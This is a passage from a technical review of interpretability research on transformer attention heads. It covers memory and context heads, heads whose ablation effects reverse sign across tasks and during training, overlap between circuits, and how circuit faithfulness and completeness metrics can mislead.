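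In Pythia-1.4B, the strongest memory head was 15.7. The model originally gave the stated answer on 26% of prompts and the remembered answer on 43%. Multiplying the head's value vectors by −0.7 changed these figures to 86.2% and 4%. A negative multiplier does more than ablate the head, because it reverses the head's contribution to the answer it normally supports. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

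Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, extended the idea from single heads to groups. They reported that memory heads and context heads in later layers have opposite effects. Their method, PH3, finds each group with path patching and then prunes it. Across eight models, pruning context heads raised the average use of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning memory heads raised the use of capitals stated in the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. These large changes in both directions are the best evidence in this literature that two groups of heads favour different answers.

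In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a different arrangement in GPT-2 small. They used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model completed 96% of them with the false answer. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favoured the false answer over the true one. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true answer and accounted for about 70% of the opposition to the false one among the model's heads.

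All of these heads attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the fact by lowering the logit of "Google", and their contributions to the logit of the true answer were below average for their layers. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The two heads therefore help the model state the fact without supplying it. They look like dampers, although the metric classifies them as supporting a rival answer.

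### How later work changed the account

When the prompt states the true answer, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress that too, so Campregher and colleagues attribute the heads' effect to general copy suppression. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer by 10, GPT-2 gave that answer less than 70% of the time. Strengthening the corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B also reduced its rate to below 70%, and most of its other responses were "the" or "also".

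They also found that many prompts contained the true answer elsewhere. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, it was part of the subject, as "Apple" is part of "Apple A5". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Suppressing one copied word seems to have often let the model copy another, so a rise in true answers is not necessarily a rise in factual recall.

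Which answer a head promotes depends on the subject matter. Yu and colleagues examined the weights of head 15.7 and found that it mainly promotes words related to geography. Applying the same multiplier on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, lowered the share of both remembered and stated answers. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that heads 18.10 and 24.5 promote the false answer for some categories of fact and the true answer for others. Their average contributions to the logit difference were 0.00 and 0.03, so a search based on averages would probably miss both heads, even though the contribution of 24.5 had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts.

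Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the sign can reverse even when the question stays the same. They zeroed heads in a small Gemma model on questions about capitals, using two kinds of misleading context. One was a single false sentence, and the other was a coherent paragraph that supported the false answer. The table gives the change in each answer's probability for the four heads whose removal most increased the stated answer in the single-sentence condition:

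| Context and answer | Head 8.0 | Head 15.6 | Head 9.3 | Head 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence: stated answer | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| One sentence: remembered answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Paragraph: stated answer | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Paragraph: remembered answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

All four heads support the remembered answer when the prompt contains one false sentence, but heads 9.3 and 13.5 support the stated answer when it contains a misleading paragraph. The paper labels all four "context heads" in the one-sentence condition, but the signs imply the opposite. The effect of removing larger components also reverses with the prompt. Removing almost any layer's attention or MLP block lowers the probability of the remembered answer when the prompt contains no false statement, but raises it when there is a misleading paragraph.

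Li, Chen and Tong conclude that influential heads can contribute to both memory and context, depending on the input they receive from earlier layers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) argues that intervening on a single head may therefore not reliably steer a model towards either source. Pruning these heads does have large effects, but those effects apply to the kind of conflict that researchers used to choose the heads. "Memory head" and "context head" are therefore better treated as descriptions of a head's effect on a set of prompts than as permanent types.

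### Opposing heads in bracket classifiers

Small models trained on artificial tasks allow a more controlled comparison. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The models had one to three layers, with two or four heads in each. The training data were compatible with two rules:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
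- Nesting: the counts are equal, and no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before or at it.

The string "(())" satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, whereas "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly with either one. The test strings had equal counts but incorrect nesting, and a model's score was the percentage it rejected. A model would therefore score 100% if it had learned the nesting rule and 0% if it had learned to count.

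Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked at where heads attend from the end of the string. They call a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening brackets. Violation-detecting heads attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last bracket is at a violation, and to the other positions otherwise. Models with either kind of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule.

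They then made every head in each model attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on the test strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Ablating one head at a time or replacing each attention pattern with its average had smaller effects in the same directions. Violation-detecting heads thus support the nesting rule and sign-matching heads oppose it, yet the presence of either kind on the test strings identified, with 94% precision, models that mostly follow the rule.

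A sign-matching head may do harm because it attends to the positions that give no reason to reject the string. This follows from its definition, since every test string has equal counts and the last bracket is therefore never a violation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conjecture that these heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

This is weak evidence for rival mechanisms within one model. When heads were classified on ordinary strings, like those in training, only 8% of the models with violation-tracking heads also had sign-matching heads, so the opposite signs come mostly from comparing different models. The result also depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When heads were classified on ordinary strings instead, ablating either kind tended to lower test accuracy, and a quarter of the sign-matching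 heads consistently favoured violations on the test strings.

The opposition didn't appear in a second task either. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In 59 of them, at least one head attended to the verb that should move to the front. The presence of such a head predicted that a model would follow the correct grammatical rule, but ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentence types by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers present the bracket result as proof that a head can correlate with a rule and still work against it, but they don't claim that this is common.

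### From opposite signs to rival mechanisms

Researchers can infer rival mechanisms from ablation effects with opposite signs only if the split between groups reflects the model and not just the sorting procedure. The heads within each group must also work together, the groups must use different information, and the heads must be specific to the conflict.

Sorting heads by the sign of their scores would produce two groups even if the scores were random noise, so the evidence that the groups in the image study have real effects comes from the held-out ablations. It is less certain which heads belong in each group. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the selection on separate halves of their data, the top 30 driving heads overlapped by 79.6% and the top 30 resisting heads by 64.7%. About a third of the resisting group therefore depends on which items they used.

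Heads with the same sign don't necessarily work together. Li, Chen and Tong ranked heads whose individual removal helped the model give the remembered answer, then removed several at once on the prompts with misleading paragraphs. The answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three, but reached only 0.14 with ten. They suggest that changing earlier heads alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently. To reduce this problem, their method saves the outputs of selected heads in an ordinary run and adds scaled copies of them in a second run, so that the intervention doesn't depend on outputs it has already changed.

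The best evidence for separate sources of information comes from GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues took questions where the model gave the remembered capital and blocked attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the country in the false statement made the remembered capital less likely, while blocking attention to the false capital made it more likely. This is consistent with two pathways, one that recalls a fact from the country's name and one that copies the capital stated in the prompt.

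A model can also give the same answer through a different pathway. Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a true statement and a false one before the question. It chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying it from the true statement instead of recalling it from the country's name. An answer that agrees with memory therefore doesn't always show that the model used a memory mechanism.

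In other cases, the opposed heads carry some of the same information. In GPT-2 small, both groups attend to the same false word. In the image study, Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect a false premise from the average activation of the resisting heads. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.89 and 0.95, and results were comparable for the driving heads. Both groups' activations therefore contain information about the conflict, possibly from the same earlier components, but the classifier results don't show that either group uses it.

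Many of the heads also have functions unrelated to the conflict. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, three of the four GPT-2 heads that most favour the false answer, are the name movers from the indirect object task. The heads that oppose them are the negative name movers. General copying and copy suppression would produce this opposition without any mechanism for weighing facts against the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that 10.0 also helps the model recall capitals in answer to ordinary questions. The head moves the country's name to the final position and seems to amplify an answer that is already strong.

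The driving heads in the image study also seem to have a broader function. Jiang and colleagues selected them using false premises about which object is present, then ablated them on premises about attributes and relations, and on a separate benchmark called SCI. The hallucination rate fell in every case:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 22.5% | 55.4% → 48.4% | 56.9% → 47.4% | 64.0% → 48.6% |
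| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 25.9% | 55.7% → 44.3% | 58.8% → 55.5% | 44.6% → 39.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 22.4% | 65.4% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 47.7% | 94.8% → 76.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 42.9% | 84.9% → 59.1% | 80.3% → 62.3% | 94.0% → 75.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 66.1% | 94.3% → 77.4% | 92.5% → 79.5% | 99.2% → 95.0% |

They interpret this as a general tendency to follow premises, which would be useful whenever the premise is true. Some evidence suggests that the driving heads help in such cases. Jiang and colleagues built an intervention that ablates these heads only when the classifier flags a conflict. Accuracy on questions without a false premise still fell from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3-8B and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B, though it changed by less than two points in the other models. These losses must come from questions the classifier wrongly flagged, which implies that the ablated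 heads help with ordinary questions too.

The driving heads may simply carry the question's content to the output, which helps when the question is accurate and misleads the model when it isn't. Researchers could test for separate pathways by patching only the routes from the premise to the driving heads and from the image to the resisting heads.

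## Whether a head with a recurring role has the same effect everywhere

The name movers in GPT-2 small have the same copying role in the indirect object task and in the prompts about the iPhone, but copying supports the right answer ("Mary") in the first case and the wrong one ("Google") in the second.

"The same role" can mean that two heads attend to the same kind of token, that they write the same kind of vector when they do, or that ablating them has the same effect on a task. Ignoring normalisation, a head's direct contribution to a logit difference is:

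direct contribution = Σ_j A(j) · [w(j, right) − w(j, wrong)]

A(j) is the head's attention from the last position to position j, and w(j, t) is what the head would add to the logit of token t if it attended only to position j. If a head's attention pattern and writing behaviour are the same in two tasks, so are A and w, but the tasks can differ in which tokens are right and wrong. Suppose a copying head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Google", and w is 3.0 for "Google" and zero for every other token. The head directly adds 2.4 to the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's when "Google" is right, and subtracts 2.4 when "Google" is wrong. The total effect also depends on later components, which neither A nor w describes.

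### The same attention patterns in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by attention pattern alone and ablated them in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of the 64 MLP blocks in each layer. On the indirect object task, all three models give the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on at least 99.6% of prompts.

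Previous token heads and induction heads qualified by their usual attention patterns. The five name mover candidates in each model attend from the last position to "Mary" more than to "John", and the five S-inhibition candidates attend to "John" at least twice as much as to "Mary". The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when each set is mean-ablated, so a positive number means the heads support the right answer. For comparison, Xu ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same layers as the candidates.

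| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy of the intact model) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token heads | +82 | −6 | −26 |
| Induction heads | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Name mover candidates | −7 | +17 | +18 |
| Random heads, same layers as the name movers | −2.7 ± 4.0 | +9.6 ± 8.8 | +0.5 ± 5.1 |
| S-inhibition candidates | +33 | +32 | −1 |
| Random heads, same layers as S-inhibition | +4.4 ± 7.3 | +6.6 ± 9.3 | +10.6 ± 13.5 |

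The previous token heads are almost indispensable in Pythia, but removing them improves accuracy in OLMo and OLMoE. Removing the name mover candidates has a clear effect only in OLMoE. In Pythia and OLMo, the effect is within about one standard deviation of that of removing random heads.

Some of the differences come from the metric. Accuracy here means that the right name has the highest logit of any token, and in OLMoE a function word or punctuation mark has a higher logit than both names on about 41% of prompts. Removing the previous token heads could raise accuracy by lowering the logits of those other tokens, without affecting the choice between the names. Accuracy can also hide an effect on that choice. Ablating the S-inhibition candidates in OLMoE hardly changes accuracy, but it lowers the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so they strongly support the right name over the wrong one.

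Joint ablation casts doubt on Xu's interpretation that the name mover candidates in Pythia only read an answer that earlier heads have already computed, without contributing to it. Removing the name mover and S-inhibition candidates together lowered accuracy by about 53 points, to 37.6%, and the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. Their separate effects on accuracy add up to 26 points. Unless removing any ten heads from those layers would do similar damage, the name mover candidates contribute when the S-inhibition candidates are missing.

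Xu reports that GPT-2 small favours the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar sentences. The wording of the prompts doesn't obviously explain such a large gap, and this is a reason for caution about the whole set of results.

Xu found a similar mixture of real differences and threshold effects on a second task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that attend most selectively from the last position to the "23". Ablating them lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. But the logit difference fell by 2.33 in OLMoE and by 1.98 in OLMo, so the effects on these two models are much closer than they appear from accuracy alone.

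### Heads that change sides between tasks

The clearest reversals in Xu's data come from a task that tests recall of who lives where. A typical prompt is "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in London. Mary lives in". Xu again selected five heads by their attention, this time to the cities. In Pythia, removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. The intact model gave the right city a higher logit than the other city on 73.2% of prompts, so at least 13 points of the improvement must come from prompts where it had given the wrong city the higher logit.

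Several of these heads belong to sets that support the right answer on another task:

| Head | Set it belongs to on another task | Effect of ablating that set | Effect of ablating the head alone on the city task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 8.5 | Heads that attend to the starting year | +69 | −13 to −23 |
| Pythia 8.7 and 12.1 | S-inhibition candidates | +33 | −13 to −23 each |
| OLMo 12.9 | Name mover candidates | +17 | −13 |
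| OLMo 12.8 | Name mover candidates | +17 | +10 |

The two OLMo heads are that model's most selective name mover candidates and are in the same layer, yet they have opposite effects on the city task. The Pythia rows are weaker evidence, because a set of heads can support an answer even if one of them opposes it. Ablating 8.5 alone on the year task would show whether that head's own effect reverses.

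Xu attributes the harm in Pythia to attention sinks, which are heads that send most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Four of the five harmful heads are sinks, and Xu suggests that their output competes with the useful computation. When Xu excluded sinks and selected five new heads, removing those heads lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

That explanation doesn't cover the fifth harmful head, 7.2, which is an induction head. Ablating it alone shows that it opposes the right answer, but it also belongs to the new set, which supports the right answer as a group. Sinks also don't have a consistent effect across models. All five heads selected in OLMo are sinks, and three of them support the right city.

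Even after a small change to the prompt, a head can attend as usual without having its usual effect. An independent researcher tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which both names occur twice, such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The duplicate token heads attended from the second "Mary" to the first about as strongly as they do for a repeated subject. The model still favoured "Mary" on 94.5% of prompts, compared with 95.4% when the park had an unrelated name, and the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have had neither name left to favour.

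The researcher did not ablate any heads, so it isn't clear how the model avoids the problem. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), who study how far the indirect object circuit generalises, distinguish three ways a model might handle a new prompt format. It might reuse the same components, use them differently, or rely on other components. Any of these could explain its success on the new prompts.

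### Circuits that overlap across tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) made an influential case that models reuse circuits. They found that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and treated this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026) recount this result in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and object that two circuits may also share a component because every task needs it.

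They tested this on five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, estimate from gradients how much patching each attention head or MLP block would change the answer, and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these lists.
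3. Zero-ablate the circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts, both for its own task and for the other five.

They measured consistency by the share of each prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the damage from different circuits:

specificity gap = drop on task A from ablating A's circuit − average drop on A from ablating the other circuits

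They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons as the units, and with two methods of estimating importance, called EAP-IG and RelP.

| Unit | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

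Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are stable across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. The result held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

This is a serious problem for inferring a shared algorithm from overlap, but the evidence concerns MLP blocks more than attention heads. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and only three are heads. Each circuit contains roughly 30 to 45 heads, so the great majority of its heads are not common to all six tasks.

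A head or MLP block that is in one task's circuit but not in another's is not necessarily specific to the first task. When Li and Subramani ablated only such components, they usually damaged other tasks about as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

The amount of overlap also depends on how researchers find the circuits. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A figure such as Merullo and colleagues' 78% is therefore hard to compare with overlaps from another method.

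The three heads common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B have quite different attention patterns:

- Head 4.10 is an attention sink. It gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and about 10% to the body of the prompt.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker (42%) and the body of the prompt (39%). On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than about nine tenths of the model's heads do.
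- Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It puts 34% on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in the indirect object task.

Li and Subramani see this as preliminary evidence that the shared heads do general-purpose work. Head 15.18 fits that description well, since it attends to whatever tokens the task is about. But their analysis covers only attention, on 16 prompts per task, and they did not ablate the three heads individually. So the fact that these heads appear in every circuit doesn't show that they support the right answer on every task. The sinks in Xu's study are a reason not to assume that head 4.10 does.

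### Sign changes during training

Effects can also reverse within one model as it learns. *Detection Without Suppression* describes a patch that raised the logit difference on the indirect object task by 0.94 early in training, when the model still preferred the repeated name. After the model learned the task, the same patch lowered the logit difference by 4.13.

Dahiya and Blondin obtained nearly identical figures in Pythia 160M, +0.95 and −4.12. They replace the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with the stream from a sentence that has "Alice" in that place. The patch replaces everything the model has computed at that position by those layers, without changing the input tokens or singling out a head.

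Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effect (+0.92 and −4.13) as the stream from the other sentence, so the change must come from losing the original state at the second "John", not from inserting "Alice". At both stages, random vectors at the first "John" raised the logit difference and random vectors at "Mary" lowered it, so the reversal is specific to the second "John".

This is a better control than the one in *Detection Without Suppression*, where patching another position changed nothing. If that position comes before the second "John", the two sentences are identical up to that point, so the patch can't have any effect.

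A head's effect can reverse without any change in its output. Suppose a head marks the second "John" as a repeat. Early in training, heads in later layers respond to the mark by raising the logit of "John" by 1.0, so the marking head has an effect of −1.0 on the logit difference. Later in training, another head learns to use the same mark to lower the logit of "John" by 5.0, and the marking head's net effect becomes +4.0.

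In Dahiya and Blondin's experiments, the head that does most to suppress the repeated name starts with no effect and comes to support the right answer during training. It doesn't start out opposing that answer. In the fully trained models, replacing this head lowered the logit difference by 2.66 in Pythia 160M, 1.76 in Pythia 410M and 1.59 in Pythia 1B. Replacing the corresponding heads in two GPT-2 models lowered it by 1.93 and 1.51.

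The heads that copy the repeated name oppose the right answer early on. Dahiya and Blondin confirmed what these heads write by changing only what they read at the first "John". When the heads read another name there, their contribution moved towards that name. This is stronger evidence of copying than an attention pattern, because it shows that the heads' output follows the word they read.

In the two GPT-2 models, the effect of one component did change sign during training, but that component was the first MLP layer, not an attention head. Replacing its output with the output from a sentence without the repetition raised the logit difference by 1.12 and 1.47 at step 1,500, and lowered it by 4.08 and 4.61 at the end of training. This layer mainly processes the identity of each token, so replacing its output is probably similar to changing the word itself. Dahiya and Blondin did change the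 word in Pythia 2.8B and found similar effects of +0.46 early in training and −4.08 at the end.

The reversal also occurs outside the indirect object task. In three Pythia models, replacing the state at the last two digits of the starting year raised the score on the task about years by 0.08 to 0.32 early in training, but lowered it by 0.67 to 0.74 at the end of training.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). Dahiya and Blondin summarise that work as finding that broad algorithms can remain stable across training and model size while the heads that carry them out change. Both can be true if the algorithm is stable once a model has learned the task, because the reversal happens while the model is still learning.

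Late training can still change how much a circuit matters. Li and Subramani tracked circuits for the indirect object task in OLMo-2-1B. For most of the main training run, ablating the circuit removed 50 to 70% more of the model's accuracy than ablating random components did. After a final stage of training on selected data, the difference was only 9 to 13%.

### What role names leave out

Researchers have applied the name "S-inhibition head", or a similar one, to heads that act in different ways. Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries, while the suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin describe write directly against "John". Xu requires only that an S-inhibition head attend to "John", but describes the ones in OLMo as lowering that name's logit. According to *Detection Without Suppression*, S-inhibition heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much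 to the logit difference as name movers do. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of S-inhibition head it refers to.

Ablating a head that acts through the name movers' queries lowers the logit difference, and so does ablating one that writes directly against "John", so a positive effect doesn't distinguish them. Path patching does, because only the first kind needs the name movers to affect the output. Joint ablation can also help. If the S-inhibition candidates in Pythia 1B worked mainly by directing the name mover candidates, removing both sets should do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Removing both did about twice as much damage as that sum. The measurement used accuracy, so a threshold could account for part of the excess, but the result doesn't support the mechanism that the name "S-inhibition" implies.

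Selecting heads by attention can put heads with opposite functions under one name. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, so they could qualify as name movers by Xu's criterion. A head that attends to "John" and copies it could likewise qualify as an S-inhibition head. The name mover candidates in Pythia may include such negative heads, which would help explain why removing the candidates slightly improved accuracy. Calculating each head's copy score from its weights would show whether they do. The term "anti-induction" is similarly ambiguous.

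### What recurrence is good evidence for

A recurring role is still useful for deciding which heads to test. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) scored 192 heads in six layers of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B by how strongly they attend to matching words in English sentences. Bektursun then froze those layers, trained a small interface that let them process strings of bits, and zeroed each head in turn on four tasks, including copying and binary addition.

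Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one task. Four of them were among the 38 heads with the highest scores on English text, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. The fifth ranked 114th.

One of the four heads, 26.28, also mattered when Bektursun used its layer in an agent trained to move cubes with a simulated robot. Zeroing the head lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while zeroing a head with a low copying score in the same layer lowered it to 46.7%. The difference was smaller on average when Bektursun repeated the comparison with five separately trained agents.

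The scores were less useful for predicting the effects of individual heads. Across the whole layer, heads with higher copying scores were not generally more important on the robot task. A version retrained on one of the bit-string tasks also still worked with all four heads removed, apparently because it relied on other heads. So heads that match words in text are more likely than average to matter on a new task, but a particular head may not.

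If an attention pattern appears in many models, training on text probably tends to produce it, though a common pattern, such as an attention sink, needn't help with a particular task. If the heads also write in the same way, as measured from their weights or by changing what they read, researchers can predict which logits will rise or fall when the heads attend to a given word.

Predicting the sign of a head's effect on a new task also requires knowing whether the word the head attends to is the right answer. For a copying head, researchers can test the prediction with two sets of prompts in which the head attends to the same word, which is the right answer in one set and a wrong answer in the other. If the head's direct effect changes sign between the sets, the head has the same role in both and the task explains the reversal. If the sign doesn't change, the head is probably doing something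 other than copying.

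## Deciding whether a set of heads is one circuit

Knowing what a head copies can help to predict the sign of its effect on a new task, but it doesn't show which heads belong together. Someone who calls a set of heads a circuit might mean any of three things:

- All the heads promote the behaviour. Such a set is uniform, meaning that the heads' ablation effects all have the same sign on a stated metric and set of inputs.
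- The heads work together, so that some of them use what others write.
- The heads reproduce the model's behaviour on their own, with everything else ablated.

A set can have one of these properties without the others. The driving heads in the image study all have effects of the same sign because the researchers selected them that way, but nobody has shown that they exchange information. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit do not all have effects of the same sign, because heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit difference. But path patching has shown connections among many of the 26, and together they nearly match the whole model's average score.

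Heads whose ablation effects have mixed signs therefore do not all promote the behaviour, but they can still form a circuit. A circuit has to explain what the model does, and the two negative heads are part of the reason the model's average logit difference is no higher than 3.56.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues test a proposed circuit C by mean-ablating everything outside it. Let F(C) be the average logit difference that remains and F(M) the average for the whole model M. C \ K is the circuit without the heads in a set K, and M \ K is the model without them. The three criteria are:

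faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in C

minimality: for every head v in C, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some set K of other heads in C

Completeness is needed because a model can contain redundant components. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the task. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one is intact and 0 otherwise. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful because it scores 3, as the full model does. But if K is all of C₁, removing K from both leaves the proposed circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still scores 3 by using C₂. The incompleteness is 3 because the proposed circuit omits C₂.

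The same example shows why minimality allows other heads to be removed first. In the circuit made of C₁ and C₂ together, removing one head from C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still works. If C₂ is removed first (K = C₂), removing the same head lowers the score from 3 to 0. Without this step, every redundant head would look unnecessary.

On the indirect object task, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's original score of 3.56. Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on every set K, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When they chose K at random or removed one class of heads at a time, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then built K one node at a time to make the difference between the two as large as possible, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. These sets mixed heads from several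 classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore complete for typical removals but fails the completeness criterion, which covers every removal.

Every head passed the minimality test, but the smallest scores were only about 1% of the model's logit difference, or 0.04. The score also ignores the direction of the effect. Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the circuit's logit difference by 0.20, and a drop of 0.20 would have given it the same score. The test can therefore show that a head matters to the circuit, but not whether it supports the behaviour.

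Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit without the negative name movers or backup heads. It kept the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads, plus two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it is better than the full circuit by faithfulness alone. It did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, because the model kept working after these removals and the naive circuit failed. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

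### How omissions can cancel

A circuit can match the model's score by leaving out supporting and opposing heads in the right proportions. Suppose that a model's supporting heads add 5 to the logit difference, its opposing heads add −2, and nothing else contributes. The model scores 3. Several candidate circuits compare with it as follows:

| Candidate circuit | Support included | Opposition included | Score | Share of the model's score |
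|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the heads | 5 | −2 | 3 | 100% |
| All supporting heads, no opposing heads | 5 | 0 | 5 | 167% |
| Some supporting heads, no opposing heads | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Most supporting heads, all opposing heads | 4 | −2 | 2 | 67% |

The circuit in the third row omits 2 units of support and 2 of opposition, yet its faithfulness is perfect. The circuit in the last row includes more of both but matches the model less well.

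Testing completeness doesn't necessarily expose the cancellation. If every head's contribution is independent of the others, then for any K:

F(M \ K) − F(C \ K) = total contribution of the heads outside C

This total doesn't depend on K. For the circuit in the third row, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, so the circuit passes the completeness test for every K, even though it leaves out every opposing head.

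Completeness does help if the omitted heads' outputs depend on the heads that K removes. Suppose the opposing heads are dampers, which cancel 40% of whatever the supporting heads write. The intact model still scores 5 − 2 = 3. If K contains all the supporting heads in the third-row circuit, removing it leaves the model with 2 units of support and 0.8 of opposition, so the model scores 1.2. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0, so the incompleteness is 1.2, which shows that something is missing from the circuit.

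Researchers can find independent opposing heads by ablating heads outside the proposed circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact. In the example, removing the omitted opposing heads raises the model's score from 3 to 5, so the circuit is incomplete despite its perfect score.

Cancellation may also explain why the naive indirect object circuit is so faithful. The circuit omits the negative heads, which should raise its score, and other useful heads, which should lower it. Wang and colleagues did not measure these effects separately, so this is a guess, but it fits the finding that the naive circuit matches the model closely until other heads are removed.

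### How much the score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues' gap of 0.46 corresponds to a score of 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the way of testing it. They found that:

- Ablating every edge outside the circuit, instead of every head outside it, gave much higher scores.
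- Using outputs from other prompts gave lower scores than using averages.
- Ablating heads at every token position, instead of keeping each circuit head only where it has a function, lowered the score.
- The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other.

The edge test with specified token positions best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, because they describe particular connections at particular positions. Its median was well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. That could happen if the test weakens opposing contributions more than supporting ones, but Miller and colleagues don't identify the cause.

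A circuit's errors can also cancel between prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. The circuit recovers 50% on the first prompt and 300% on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the two percentages gives 175%.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores on the same data. Scores on individual prompts ranged from below 0% to well above 100%, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. Such outliers arise easily when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence about the circuit. The wide spread among ordinary prompts is more worrying. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at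 the worst cases as well as the average.

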